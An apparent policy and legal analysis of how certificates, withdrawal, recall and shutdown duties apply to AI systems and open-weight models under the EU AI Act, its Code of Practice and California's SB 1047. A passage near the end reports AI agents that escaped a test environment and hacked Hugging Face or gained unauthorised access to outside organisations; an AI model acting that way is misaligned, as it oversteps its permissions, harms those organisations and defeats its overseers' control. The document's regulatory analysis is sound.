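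Some risks from AI models are similar. Suppose a government office uses an open-weight model to sort benefit claims, and later tests show that the model often misreads claims. The office can check a list, see that the model's certificate has expired or been revoked, and choose a replacement. Copies elsewhere would keep running, but that would not affect the claimants, because the harm came from this office's use of the model.

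A list of this kind does not stop a person who wants a model for writing malware or producing abuse imagery. That person sells nothing to the government and faces no audit, and the victims are other people. Similarly, criminals who encrypt a hospital's files for ransom can use a free cryptographic library whether or not it has a current FIPS certificate. Few people would call that a failure of the FIPS programme, because the programme exists to protect the users of cryptography. But misuse by strangers is one of the main objections to publishing the weights of a dangerous model, so a certificate that does not prevent it leaves much of the problem unsolved.

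Publishing a revocation could make misuse slightly easier. If a certifier announced that it had revoked a model's certificate because the model's safeguards were easy to remove, careful organisations would probably stop using the model, but people looking for weak safeguards would learn which one to download. Attackers can also read NIST's lists, but the users of a flawed cryptographic module can protect themselves by replacing it. The victims of a misused model cannot, because the attackers are the ones running it.

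## Four- and five-year certificates under the EU AI Act

Once the relevant parts of the EU AI Act apply, providers of some high-risk AI systems will need a certificate from an outside assessor before they can supply those systems. Each certificate will last at most four or five years. It covers the finished system rather than the model inside it, and its expiry restricts what the provider can supply next but does not require existing customers to stop using what they have.

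### Which systems need a certificate

The Act has two lists of high-risk systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and biometrics (analysing people's faces, voices or other physical traits). When a system needs an outside assessment, it is usually done by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out such assessments.

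Under *Article 44*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a certificate is valid for the period it states, up to five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system. The provider can request extensions of up to the same length, but the notified body must reassess the system each time. A supplement to a certificate, such as one covering a modified version, ends with the certificate.

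If a notified body finds before a certificate expires that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. The expiry date is therefore mainly a safeguard against faults that nobody has noticed or reported.

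Few systems will have such a certificate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can require assessment by an outside body. These systems identify people at a distance, categorise them by physical traits, or infer their emotions. Even then, Article 43 lets a provider assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that the Commission recognises as a way of meeting the law. A company that sells software for sorting job applications assesses its own system, so there is no certificate to expire, even though the system is high-risk.

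The provider of an Annex I system follows the procedure in the product's own safety law and adds the AI requirements to it. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has followed harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps that option as long as it has also applied recognised standards or specifications that cover the AI requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery from this list to a separate regime under its own regulation.

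None of these requirements applies yet. Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many early systems will need no certificate even then. A provider that has lawfully supplied at least one unit before the relevant date can keep supplying the same type without certification until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells one copy of a biometric system in November 2027 could sell the unchanged system for years without a certificate. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

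### The certificate and the model inside the system

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. An AI system takes inputs and produces outputs such as predictions, decisions or text for a purpose. A file of weights on a hub is normally a model. It becomes part of a system when someone adds the components that let people use it, such as an interface.

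Article 44 covers only systems. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which do not include obtaining a certificate. One open-weight model could therefore be inside ten certified systems with different expiry dates, and inside thousands of systems that need no certificate. If one notified body found a fault in the model and withdrew a certificate, the other nine certificates would remain valid until the bodies responsible for them acted.

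Who oversees the assessment depends partly on who developed the model. If the same company, or two companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it and delegates the work to a notified body. Exceptions include AI in Annex I products and some systems provided by police and border authorities. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model generally remains under national supervision.

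That company is responsible for the whole system but may know little about how the developer trained the model. The amended Article 25 requires the company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how this will work when a company has downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, because the model's developer may not know that the company exists.

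### What expiry stops

The Commission's *Blue Guide* (2022), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains how EU product law distinguishes placing a product on the market from making it available. A manufacturer or importer places a product on the market by supplying it for the first time in the Union. Later supplies, from a wholesaler to a shop or from the shop to a customer, count as making it available. Supply can be free of charge, but it must be part of a commercial activity.

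Physical goods are placed on the market item by item. Suppose a company's certificate for its safety helmets ends on 30 June. It can keep supplying new helmets until then, as the European Commission's note on protective equipment, *Validity of an EC type-examination certificate and revision of harmonised standards*, explains. A helmet that reached a wholesaler on 29 June is already on the market, so the wholesaler can sell it to a shop in August and the shop can sell it to a builder in October. A helmet still in the manufacturer's warehouse on 1 July is not on the market, even if it was made on the same day as the first, and the manufacturer needs a valid certificate before supplying it.

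Once the builder has bought the helmet, the rules for new products no longer apply to it. Authorities can still order a recall if the helmet proves dangerous, but the builder can keep wearing it after the certificate expires. Expiry therefore mostly affects the manufacturer, which has to renew the certificate or stop supplying new helmets.

### When a provider places software on the market

How this applies to downloads is less clear, because the developer has no warehouse of finished copies. The European Commission dealt with the problem for another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets cybersecurity requirements for software and connected devices. The March 2026 draft of its *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* treats a developer that offers a finished program for download as having manufactured "a virtually infinite number of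 copies" and supplied them all at once. Every copy of that version therefore counts as placed on the market on the day of the first offer, no matter when someone downloads it.

In the draft's example, a company first offers version 1.0.0 of a program on 1 January 2028. One customer buys it that day and another on 15 January, but both copies count as placed on the market on 1 January. A minor update keeps the original date, while a substantial modification, such as an unforeseen change that creates new security risks, counts as a new product with a new date.

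The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), says that the Commission adopted the final guidance on 27 July 2026 and kept this rule. Later downloads of the same version make the product available without placing it on the market again. Variants with different components or features count as separate products. *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance*, by the technology company Star, gives the example of a Windows build and a Linux build. The draft limits the rule to standalone software delivered digitally. A program on a USB stick falls under the rule for helmets, because the stick with the program on it is the product.

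If the same reading applied to the AI Act, an expiry date would have little effect. Suppose a provider holds a certificate from February 2028 to January 2032 and offers a downloadable system on the first day. All copies of that version would count as placed on the market in February 2028, when the certificate was valid. A customer who downloaded it in March 2032 would receive a product already on the market, and the *Blue Guide* generally allows such products to remain on sale or otherwise be supplied. The provider would need a valid certificate only for its next substantially modified version.

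This is an inference from guidance on a different law, and the difference between the two readings is large:

| Supply by the provider | If each copy counts separately | If all copies count from the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| First download, February 2028 | Needs a valid certificate | Needs a valid certificate |
| Same version, January 2032 | Needs a valid certificate, and has one | Already on the market |
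| Same version, March 2032 | Not allowed without renewal | Probably allowed |
| Version with a minor fix, March 2032 | Not allowed without renewal | Probably allowed |
| Substantially modified version, March 2032 | Not allowed without a new assessment | Not allowed without a new assessment |

There are good reasons to read the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act in the same way. They define making a product available almost identically, and a downloadable AI system can fall under both. If the readings differed, a single download in 2032 would be a new placing on the market under the AI Act and a continued supply under the Cyber Resilience Act. The practical problem is also the same, since downloading an AI system creates a new copy, as downloading any other program does.

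But the draft guidance expressly excludes other EU laws, and Orrick notes that the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act interact. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what either law means.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also supports the opposite view. Its explanation of the exemption for older systems refers to "individual units" of the same type that providers "may continue" to place on the market after the first one. Under that wording, later units count as new placings, as with helmets. This is not decisive, because the lawmakers were explaining a transitional rule that also covers AI inside physical products and may not have been thinking about downloads.

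The stronger objection is that counting every copy from the first offer would give the time limit in Article 44 little effect. A provider that never changed its software would never need to renew its certificate, even though attackers' methods and the people using the system might change a great deal in four years. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. But the limit would still matter to providers that substantially modify their systems, as most companies that sell AI probably will within four years.

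A provider can avoid a dispute by renewing on time. Under either reading, the expiry date governs supply by businesses. The *Blue Guide* does not normally count occasional supplies by hobbyists as commercial activity, so a volunteer who re-uploads a model, as people did with WizardLM-2, would probably not be making it available in the legal sense.

### Withdrawal and recall

Withdrawing a system from the market only stops further supply, so the Act relies on recall to reach copies that customers already have. Article 3 defines both measures by their aim, not their result. A provider that writes to every customer asking them to delete a system has therefore carried out a recall, even if half of them keep it.

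Recall also covers only systems that someone has made available to deployers. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who runs a faulty system at home is therefore not a deployer. The definitions of withdrawal and recall refer only to AI systems, so they do not cover a file of weights that nobody has built into one.

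If a provider has reason to think that a high-risk system it has supplied breaks the rules, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities and any notified body that issued a certificate.

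Article 79 gives similar powers to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale. An authority that suspects such a risk evaluates the system and, if it finds that the system breaks the rules, can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The company must do this for every affected system it has made available in the Union. If the company fails to act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

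Expiry alone probably triggers neither article for copies already supplied, because the duties depend on a fault or a risk, and a system can still meet every technical requirement the day after its certificate ends. The duties continue after expiry, so a provider cannot escape responsibility for a dangerous system by letting its certificate lapse.

Copies that people have downloaded are hard to recall. Parliament and Council acknowledged a similar difficulty when they banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and providers of the systems it covers may have to correct misuse that others report. The lawmakers wrote that these corrections should be reasonable for the particular system, given how the provider released it, for example as open source. They expected more of providers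 that keep control through a platform or website, such as following up reports of misuse. The ban is separate from the certificate rules, but authorities could well take the same approach to recalling a certified system.

### An emotion-recognition system after its certificate expires

Suppose a company sells a system that uses video of viewers' faces to estimate how they feel about advertisements. The company fine-tunes an open-weight model that can interpret images on labelled recordings, then adds software for uploading videos and reading the results. Its customers are market-research agencies. Some use the system on the company's server, and others install it on their own computers.

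Emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses that can need an outside certificate. The company first offers the system in February 2028, too late for the exemption for older systems, and has not fully applied harmonised standards. It therefore goes to a notified body, which issues a certificate for the maximum four years, from 1 February 2028 to 31 January 2032. The company does not renew the certificate, although nobody has found a fault in the system.

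The company still controls the copy on its own server and could switch it off on the day of expiry. It is uncertain whether the company must do so for existing subscribers, who gained access while the certificate was valid. The *Blue Guide* does not treat repeated rental of the same product as a new placing on the market, and a court might see a subscription as a kind of rental. The Cyber Resilience Act guidance is little help because that law generally excludes software that users only reach remotely. New subscribers are a harder case because they had no access before. If an authority ordered the company to stop, every subscriber would lose access at once.

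One agency installed the system in 2030. Its copy works as before on 1 February 2032, and the agency can probably go on using it lawfully. It still has a deployer's duties, such as following the instructions and having competent staff oversee the system. Its clients may require a valid certificate by contract, and the agency would then have to stop using the system even though the Act does not require it to.

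Suppose that in March 2032 the company discovers that the system badly misreads the faces of older people. If this breaches the Act's requirements, Article 20 applies to the agency's copy even though the certificate has expired. If the software regularly checks its licence with the company's server, the company can disable it. If it runs entirely offline, the company has to ask the agency to install a corrected version or stop using the system. The European Commission warns deployers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that a substantial modification can make them subject to a provider's obligations. If the agency retrains the system on its own videos in a way the original assessment did not foresee, and this affects whether the system meets the requirements, the agency may need its own certificate.

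A new customer asks for a download in March 2032. If each copy is placed on the market separately, the company must refuse until it has renewed the certificate. If the first offer placed all copies on the market, the company can probably supply the 2028 version but not a substantially modified one. Under either reading, a reseller that bought the program on a USB stick in 2031 could sell that stick, because the company had already placed it on the market.

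The original open-weight model is still on the hub, where anyone can download it. The company's certificate never covered those weights. The model's developer did not apply for the certificate, has no duty to renew it and may never learn that it has expired. The Commission has separate powers over providers of general-purpose models, including under Article 93, and can use them whether or not a certificate has expired.

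Someone unconnected with the company downloads the same weights and fine-tunes them to recognise emotions. Neither the company's certificate nor its expiry affects this person. If they run the resulting model at home for their own interest, they are not a deployer under the Act. If they sell it in the Union as an emotion-recognition system, they become a provider and must complete their own assessment before the first sale. A free and open-source licence does not exempt them, because the Act's exemption for systems released under such licences excludes high-risk ones.

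A person who fine-tunes an open-weight model might also post the new weights on a hub for free, as a hobby. Posting them is probably not a commercial supply, and the weights alone are probably not a complete AI system, so the person would need no certificate. An agency that built a system around those weights for its own work would be putting it into service as a provider, and would have to complete an assessment before using it. But an authority would have no certificate it could use to find the agency, and the publisher might not know that the agency had downloaded the weights.

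## EU duties on model providers after the weights are public

The AI Act gives the developer of a general-purpose AI model continuing duties rather than requiring a certificate to supply the model in the European Union. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For an open-weight model, they have the most effect before the weights go public. Afterwards, the developer must keep monitoring for problems and reporting them, but it can stop only its own supply of the model.

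### Duties without a certificate

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out who has these duties. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As a rule of thumb, it treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes about that much. The developer becomes the model's provider when it first supplies the model in the Union, such as by uploading it to a hub. Hosting the model does not make the hub its provider.

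A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the Union must also appoint a representative in the Union.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, an open-weight model must have a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model, and the provider cannot charge for any of this. A non-commercial licence, like the one Meta first attached to LLaMA, would not qualify, nor would one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The Apache 2.0 licence that Microsoft used for WizardLM-2 probably would. The Commission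 also accepts narrow, proportionate licence restrictions on dangerous uses.

The exemption exists because an open release already gives outsiders much of the information they need. But it is a drawback when something goes wrong, because a small foreign developer may have nobody in the Union for the Commission to contact.

The exemption does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models, including open-source ones, must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

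A model can also lose its systemic-risk status. The Commission expects the level of capability that counts as "most advanced" to change over time, and a provider whose model it has designated can ask it to reconsider after six months. An open-weight model could therefore lose this status because newer models had overtaken it, and its provider would then have fewer duties even though people were still running the model.

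### What the Code of Practice requires before release

Providers of systemic-risk models can meet the extra duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out the safety rules and assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have to follow them.

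Before a signatory first supplies a model, it must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and any other risks it identifies. Under Measure 4.2, it may supply the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. That judgment must include a safety margin, because tests may understate what the model can do, its capabilities may improve later, and users may bypass its safeguards.

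Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that suit how the provider plans to distribute the model and that should withstand attacks including fine-tuning. A filter on the provider's server would therefore not be enough for an open-weight model. One of the safeguards the chapter lists is to withhold the weights at first and give access to a limited group of users.

The provider must also send the AI Office a report on the model and its risks. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify the decision to go ahead and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

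Suppose a provider considers its model safe to publish because the model cannot plan a cyberattack without expert help. The provider might list two conditions that would defeat this argument: someone fine-tunes the model on expert material, or connects it to better hacking tools. If the provider hosted the model, it could respond to either event by restricting access. It cannot restrict access to published weights, so it has to assess before release how likely each event is.

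Measure 4.2 supports this approach, because a provider must also hold back if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. But "soon" is vague. A provider that expected its argument to fail within three months would have to wait or add safeguards, while one that expected it to last three years could probably publish, even though many copies may still be in use by then.

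Commitment 6 requires the provider to protect the weights from theft and leaks until it publishes or securely deletes them. The duty ends at publication because there is no reason to steal a file that anyone can download. Any stronger version the provider has kept private would presumably still need protection.

The same commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model people can already download. One developer's decision to publish a model can therefore relieve other developers of the duty to guard their weaker models. This is reasonable if the downloadable model is better at everything, but the chapter gives no method for comparing models when one is weaker in general but stronger at, say, designing viruses.

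### Reviews and monitoring after release

Where a certificate has an end date, the Code relies more on event-triggered review, in which a stated event, such as a serious incident, starts a reassessment. Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. Apart from incidents, the examples include:

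- one of the conditions that the provider listed under Measure 7.2 has come true;
- the model has become more capable, for instance through access to new tools or more computing power when it runs;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
- researchers have found better tests, or have shown that the old ones were misleading.

This suits open-weight models better than a fixed date does. The published file never changes, but what people can do with it may change within weeks if someone builds a better tool around it. Under a four-year certificate, that change would go unnoticed unless somebody reported it.

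The Code also requires a provider to send an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. The provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. If outsiders have given an open-weight model much better tools since the last report, its provider would have a weak argument for skipping the update just because the weights have not changed.

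The six-monthly rule stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the provider's most capable. The event-triggered duty continues, but the provider has less reason to look for events that affect an old product. Users may still be using the old model, as LLaMA's steady downloads suggest.

To learn of these events, the provider has to monitor the model under Measure 3.5. Some of the suggested methods, such as analysing logs of users' questions and the model's answers, work only on the provider's own servers. Others are available to any provider: collecting feedback, paying people who find flaws, supporting outside research, and searching software repositories, malware and public forums for signs of misuse. If the provider also runs the model in its own products, it must monitor the model there. That could reveal a fault common to all copies, but little about how people use versions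 whose safeguards they have removed.

It is unclear when the monitoring can stop. The chapter defines it as lasting until the model's retirement "from being made available on the market". If deleting the model from Hugging Face counts as retirement, the provider can stop monitoring that day, however many people have copies. But if hosting companies still sell access to the model, it is arguably still on the market. In its guidelines, the European Commission includes use in a model's lifecycle and expects risk assessment throughout. A provider that stopped monitoring as soon as it deleted the model would therefore be taking a legal risk.

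The provider must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property or the environment within 15. These periods start when the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider of a hosted model may find this in its own records, but the provider of an open-weight model usually depends on someone else to tell it. The Code therefore requires it to make reporting easy for users and modifiers, and to check sources such as police and media reports. Even then, investigators may know only the name of a derivative and not the model it is based on.

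Once a provider knows about a problem, it can warn users, publish a corrected version or offer tools that reduce the risk. Careful users may well act on the warning. The provider can also still decide not to release any new version of the model, and it must finish a new assessment before it supplies one that it has deliberately changed.

A review of one model can also affect another. The Code lets a provider skip some checks, including independent testing, if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that has gone through assessment or was on the market before the Code. If the reference model loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the skipped checks. This rule is the closest the Code comes to an expiring certificate. If the provider has published the new model's weights by then, a bad result in those checks can no longer prevent the release.

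### Withdrawal and recall of a published model

If a provider finds that the risks of a model already on the market have become unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to restrict supply, withdraw the model or recall it, as necessary. The European Commission can also require these steps. Under *Article 93*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, it may request that a provider comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

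The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

A provider could restrict the supply of an open-weight model by changing its licence, which the Code gives as an example. But people who downloaded the model under Apache 2.0 would keep their old permissions, so the new terms would mostly affect later versions. The provider could withdraw the model by deleting its own pages and no longer serving it, but other people's copies could stay online, as they did with Stable Diffusion 1.5.

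A recall is harder to define because the Act's definition concerns AI systems in the hands of professional users, and neither Article 93 nor the Code explains what recalling a file of weights would involve. A provider could ask hubs to remove copies, write to the users it knows, and offer a safer replacement. Fining a provider for copies it cannot find would seem unfair, so it might comply fully with a recall while most copies stayed in use. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission cannot use it to order a hub to delete the weights or a user to stop running them.

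The power could be much more effective if a provider already served a model over the internet and planned to publish the weights later. The model would already be on the market, so the Commission could ask the provider to keep offering it only as a hosted service. The Commission would need to act before the provider uploaded the weights. It might have the evidence to do so, because the provider would already have sent its report and people would be using the model.

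The duties on model providers began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Euractiv reported that they covered security, safety and copyright, but did not learn the names of the companies (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

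As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 against any model, open-weight or hosted, though it has mentioned the possibility. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". He was answering a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), several of which had caused security incidents.

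The best-known requests for information also concern agents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI after one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and questioned Anthropic after a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In these cases the companies could shut the model down themselves. A case about published weights would show what the Commission expects of a provider that cannot shut its model down.

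Such a case might start with a complaint from a company that builds systems on someone else's model. Since 31 July 2026, these companies have been able to report the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They may notice a fault in downloaded weights before the original developer does. It is unclear whether the AI Office could follow up many complaints. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

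### Models released before August 2025

If a general-purpose model was on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111 gives its provider until 2 August 2027 to comply. This deadline resembles an expiry date in that a provider that has done nothing by then will be in breach. The Commission will be able to fine the provider or ask it to withdraw the model, but neither measure will affect copies that have already been downloaded.

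Most of what the provider must produce by then is paperwork, such as the copyright policy and the summary of training data, but a model that poses systemic risk also needs a risk assessment. Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers of these older models need not retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gaps.

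With an open-weight model, the public loses less from the concession than it may seem, because people could keep the old file even if the provider retrained the model.

The August 2027 deadline might encourage providers to abandon old models. A company that earns nothing from a 2023 model may prefer to delete the official page rather than reconstruct how it trained the model. The guidelines do not settle whether deletion before the deadline would end the company's duties. If it did, users of the remaining copies would have no official page and no summary of the training data.

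The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model with one lifecycle, so a fine-tuned version that the original provider publishes later does not count as a new model. A provider that first supplied a model in 2024 and published an improved version from the same training run in 2026 would probably still have until August 2027 to comply for both.

### Modified, excluded and abandoned models

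Under the Commission's guidelines, another party that modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 2 × 10²⁴. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is about 3.3 × 10²² operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for one with systemic risk, a third of the legal threshold in each case. A company that becomes a provider this way needs to document only its own changes, but if the original model posed systemic risk,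 it also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use close to a third of the original model's training compute. Microsoft's team, for example, made WizardLM-2 by fine-tuning another developer's base model. Unless the team used an unusual amount of computing power, the Commission would probably not regard Microsoft as WizardLM-2's provider, even though Microsoft chose the training data, named the model and published it.

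The test also misses most people who remove a model's safeguards, because this usually takes a tiny fraction of the original computing power. The Commission could argue that a modification that used little computing power had greatly increased the systemic risk, since the one-third figure is only indicative. But it tells developers in its *General FAQ* that they become providers specifically when they exceed a third, so a modifier below that level would have good reason to think they are not a provider.

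There is a sensible argument for leaving the original provider responsible for small modifications. The Commission chose the threshold partly because an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how large modifications will change the risk. The provider can foresee that people will fine-tune away refusals, and under the Code, it should take this into account before release. But nobody has to assess the particular derivative that someone later uses to cause harm.

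Merging models takes very little computing, but the guidelines count the computing power used to produce all the merged weights towards the new model's total. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. By this count, the merged model would be above the systemic-risk threshold, although neither parent was and it may be no more capable than they were.

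| What happens | Who is the model's provider |
|---|---|
| A developer uploads its model to a hub | The developer |
| Someone re-uploads an unchanged copy | Probably still the developer |
| Someone fine-tunes it with a third of the original computing power or less | Normally still the developer |
| Someone fine-tunes it with more than a third | The modifier, for the modified version |
| The developer clearly excludes the EU, and a company sells a system there with the model inside | The company that sells the system |
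| The developer ceases to exist | The guidelines give no rule |

A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a provider there by clearly and unequivocally excluding the distribution and use of its model on the EU market, including as part of other companies' systems. If a company in Europe builds the model into a system anyway and puts that system on the market, the company becomes the model's provider.

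That gives the Commission someone to hold responsible, but the company may be unable to do what the Act requires. It would have to summarise training data it has never seen and, for a systemic-risk model, assess risks that depend on how someone else trained the model. It would probably also be breaching the developer's licence. A cautious company would choose another model, so the rule may keep some excluded models out of commercial products. The rule does not affect someone in the Union who downloads the weights and runs them at home.

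The gap is wider when a provider disappears. A company may go bankrupt, or a volunteer group may disband. The Commission usually treats the coordinator of a consortium as the provider of its models, but a coordinator can dissolve too. A buyer that took over the model and supplied it under its own name might become the new provider. Without such a buyer, the duties do not pass to the hub, to people who keep copies, or to developers who make small modifications. Companies that build systems on the model remain responsible for those systems, but nobody has to monitor the model itself, update its safety report or answer a request under Article 93.

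## US measures that stop at the copies a developer controls

The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a published model, but it is unclear what a recall would involve. American lawmakers and officials have mostly avoided that problem by limiting their measures to copies the developer controls. California's legislature voted in 2024 to require an off switch for the largest models. The federal government restricted exports of model weights in 2025, and in June 2026 it issued an order that led the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models. None of these measures would have stopped a copy of published weights from running on someone else's computer.

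### The "full shutdown" duty in SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It also had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one could disrupt critical infrastructure.

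The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, along with the model itself and all its derivatives if the developer controlled them. It counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A developer that published a model's weights therefore did not need to be able to stop copies on other people's computers, because it did not control them.

The legislature reached this wording after several attempts. An early draft covered copies held by "a person", which could have meant anyone. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by the blogger Zvi, reproduces an amendment that replaced this with copies held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. The amendment also excluded models obtained under a standard licence open to everyone, as most open-weight licences are. Zvi thought the bill had always been meant to work this way.

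The California Chamber of Commerce still objected that developers would have to build shutdown into their models and could be liable for uses they had no control over, which would discourage them from publishing weights. It also found the new exclusion hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing, quotes these complaints and proposes a simpler definition. Under this definition, developers could put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that trained or ran the model, and would not have to cover derivatives outside their control. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

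The dispute continued anyway in August 2024, when the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that a kill switch would devastate the open-source community, because developers would hesitate to build on programs that someone might delete. She also warned that students and academic researchers depended on open-weight models. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had already given the same assurance, according to Transformer's *Wiener*.

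Marcus was right about the shutdown duty, at least in the final text. But open-weight developers had other reasons to worry. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, said in the school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that a company releasing open-source code cannot track how others change it. He thought the amendments had helped but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

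That burden came mainly from a separate rule on release, which was not limited to copies the developer controlled. A developer could not make a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included a weapon that caused mass casualties and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer's tests had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A company that wanted to publish weights therefore had to consider what other people might do with them, even though it would never have to shut down those people's copies.

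The final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less, so the definition left out most copies altered this way. This gap may have been a drafting mistake. A regulator could still have argued that the original model materially enabled the harm, because the rule on release also covered the original.

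The June version of the bill would have required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill instead required annual audits from 2026. These may be more useful than a single certificate for hosted models, since the developer can correct what the auditor finds. But the certificate would have been more useful for open-weight models, because an auditor who objects a year after publication is too late to keep the weights private.

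The bill could also have affected some copies outside the developer's control. If a customer rented enough computing power to train a model of the size the bill covered, the cluster's operator would have had to be able to shut down the machines the customer used to train or run models. This could have stopped someone from running published weights in a very large data centre, but not on a few rented chips.

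Newsom (2024) gave other reasons for the veto. He thought the bill relied too much on a model's size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His message does not mention open weights or the shutdown duty, so the veto is weak evidence that either was the bill's main defect.

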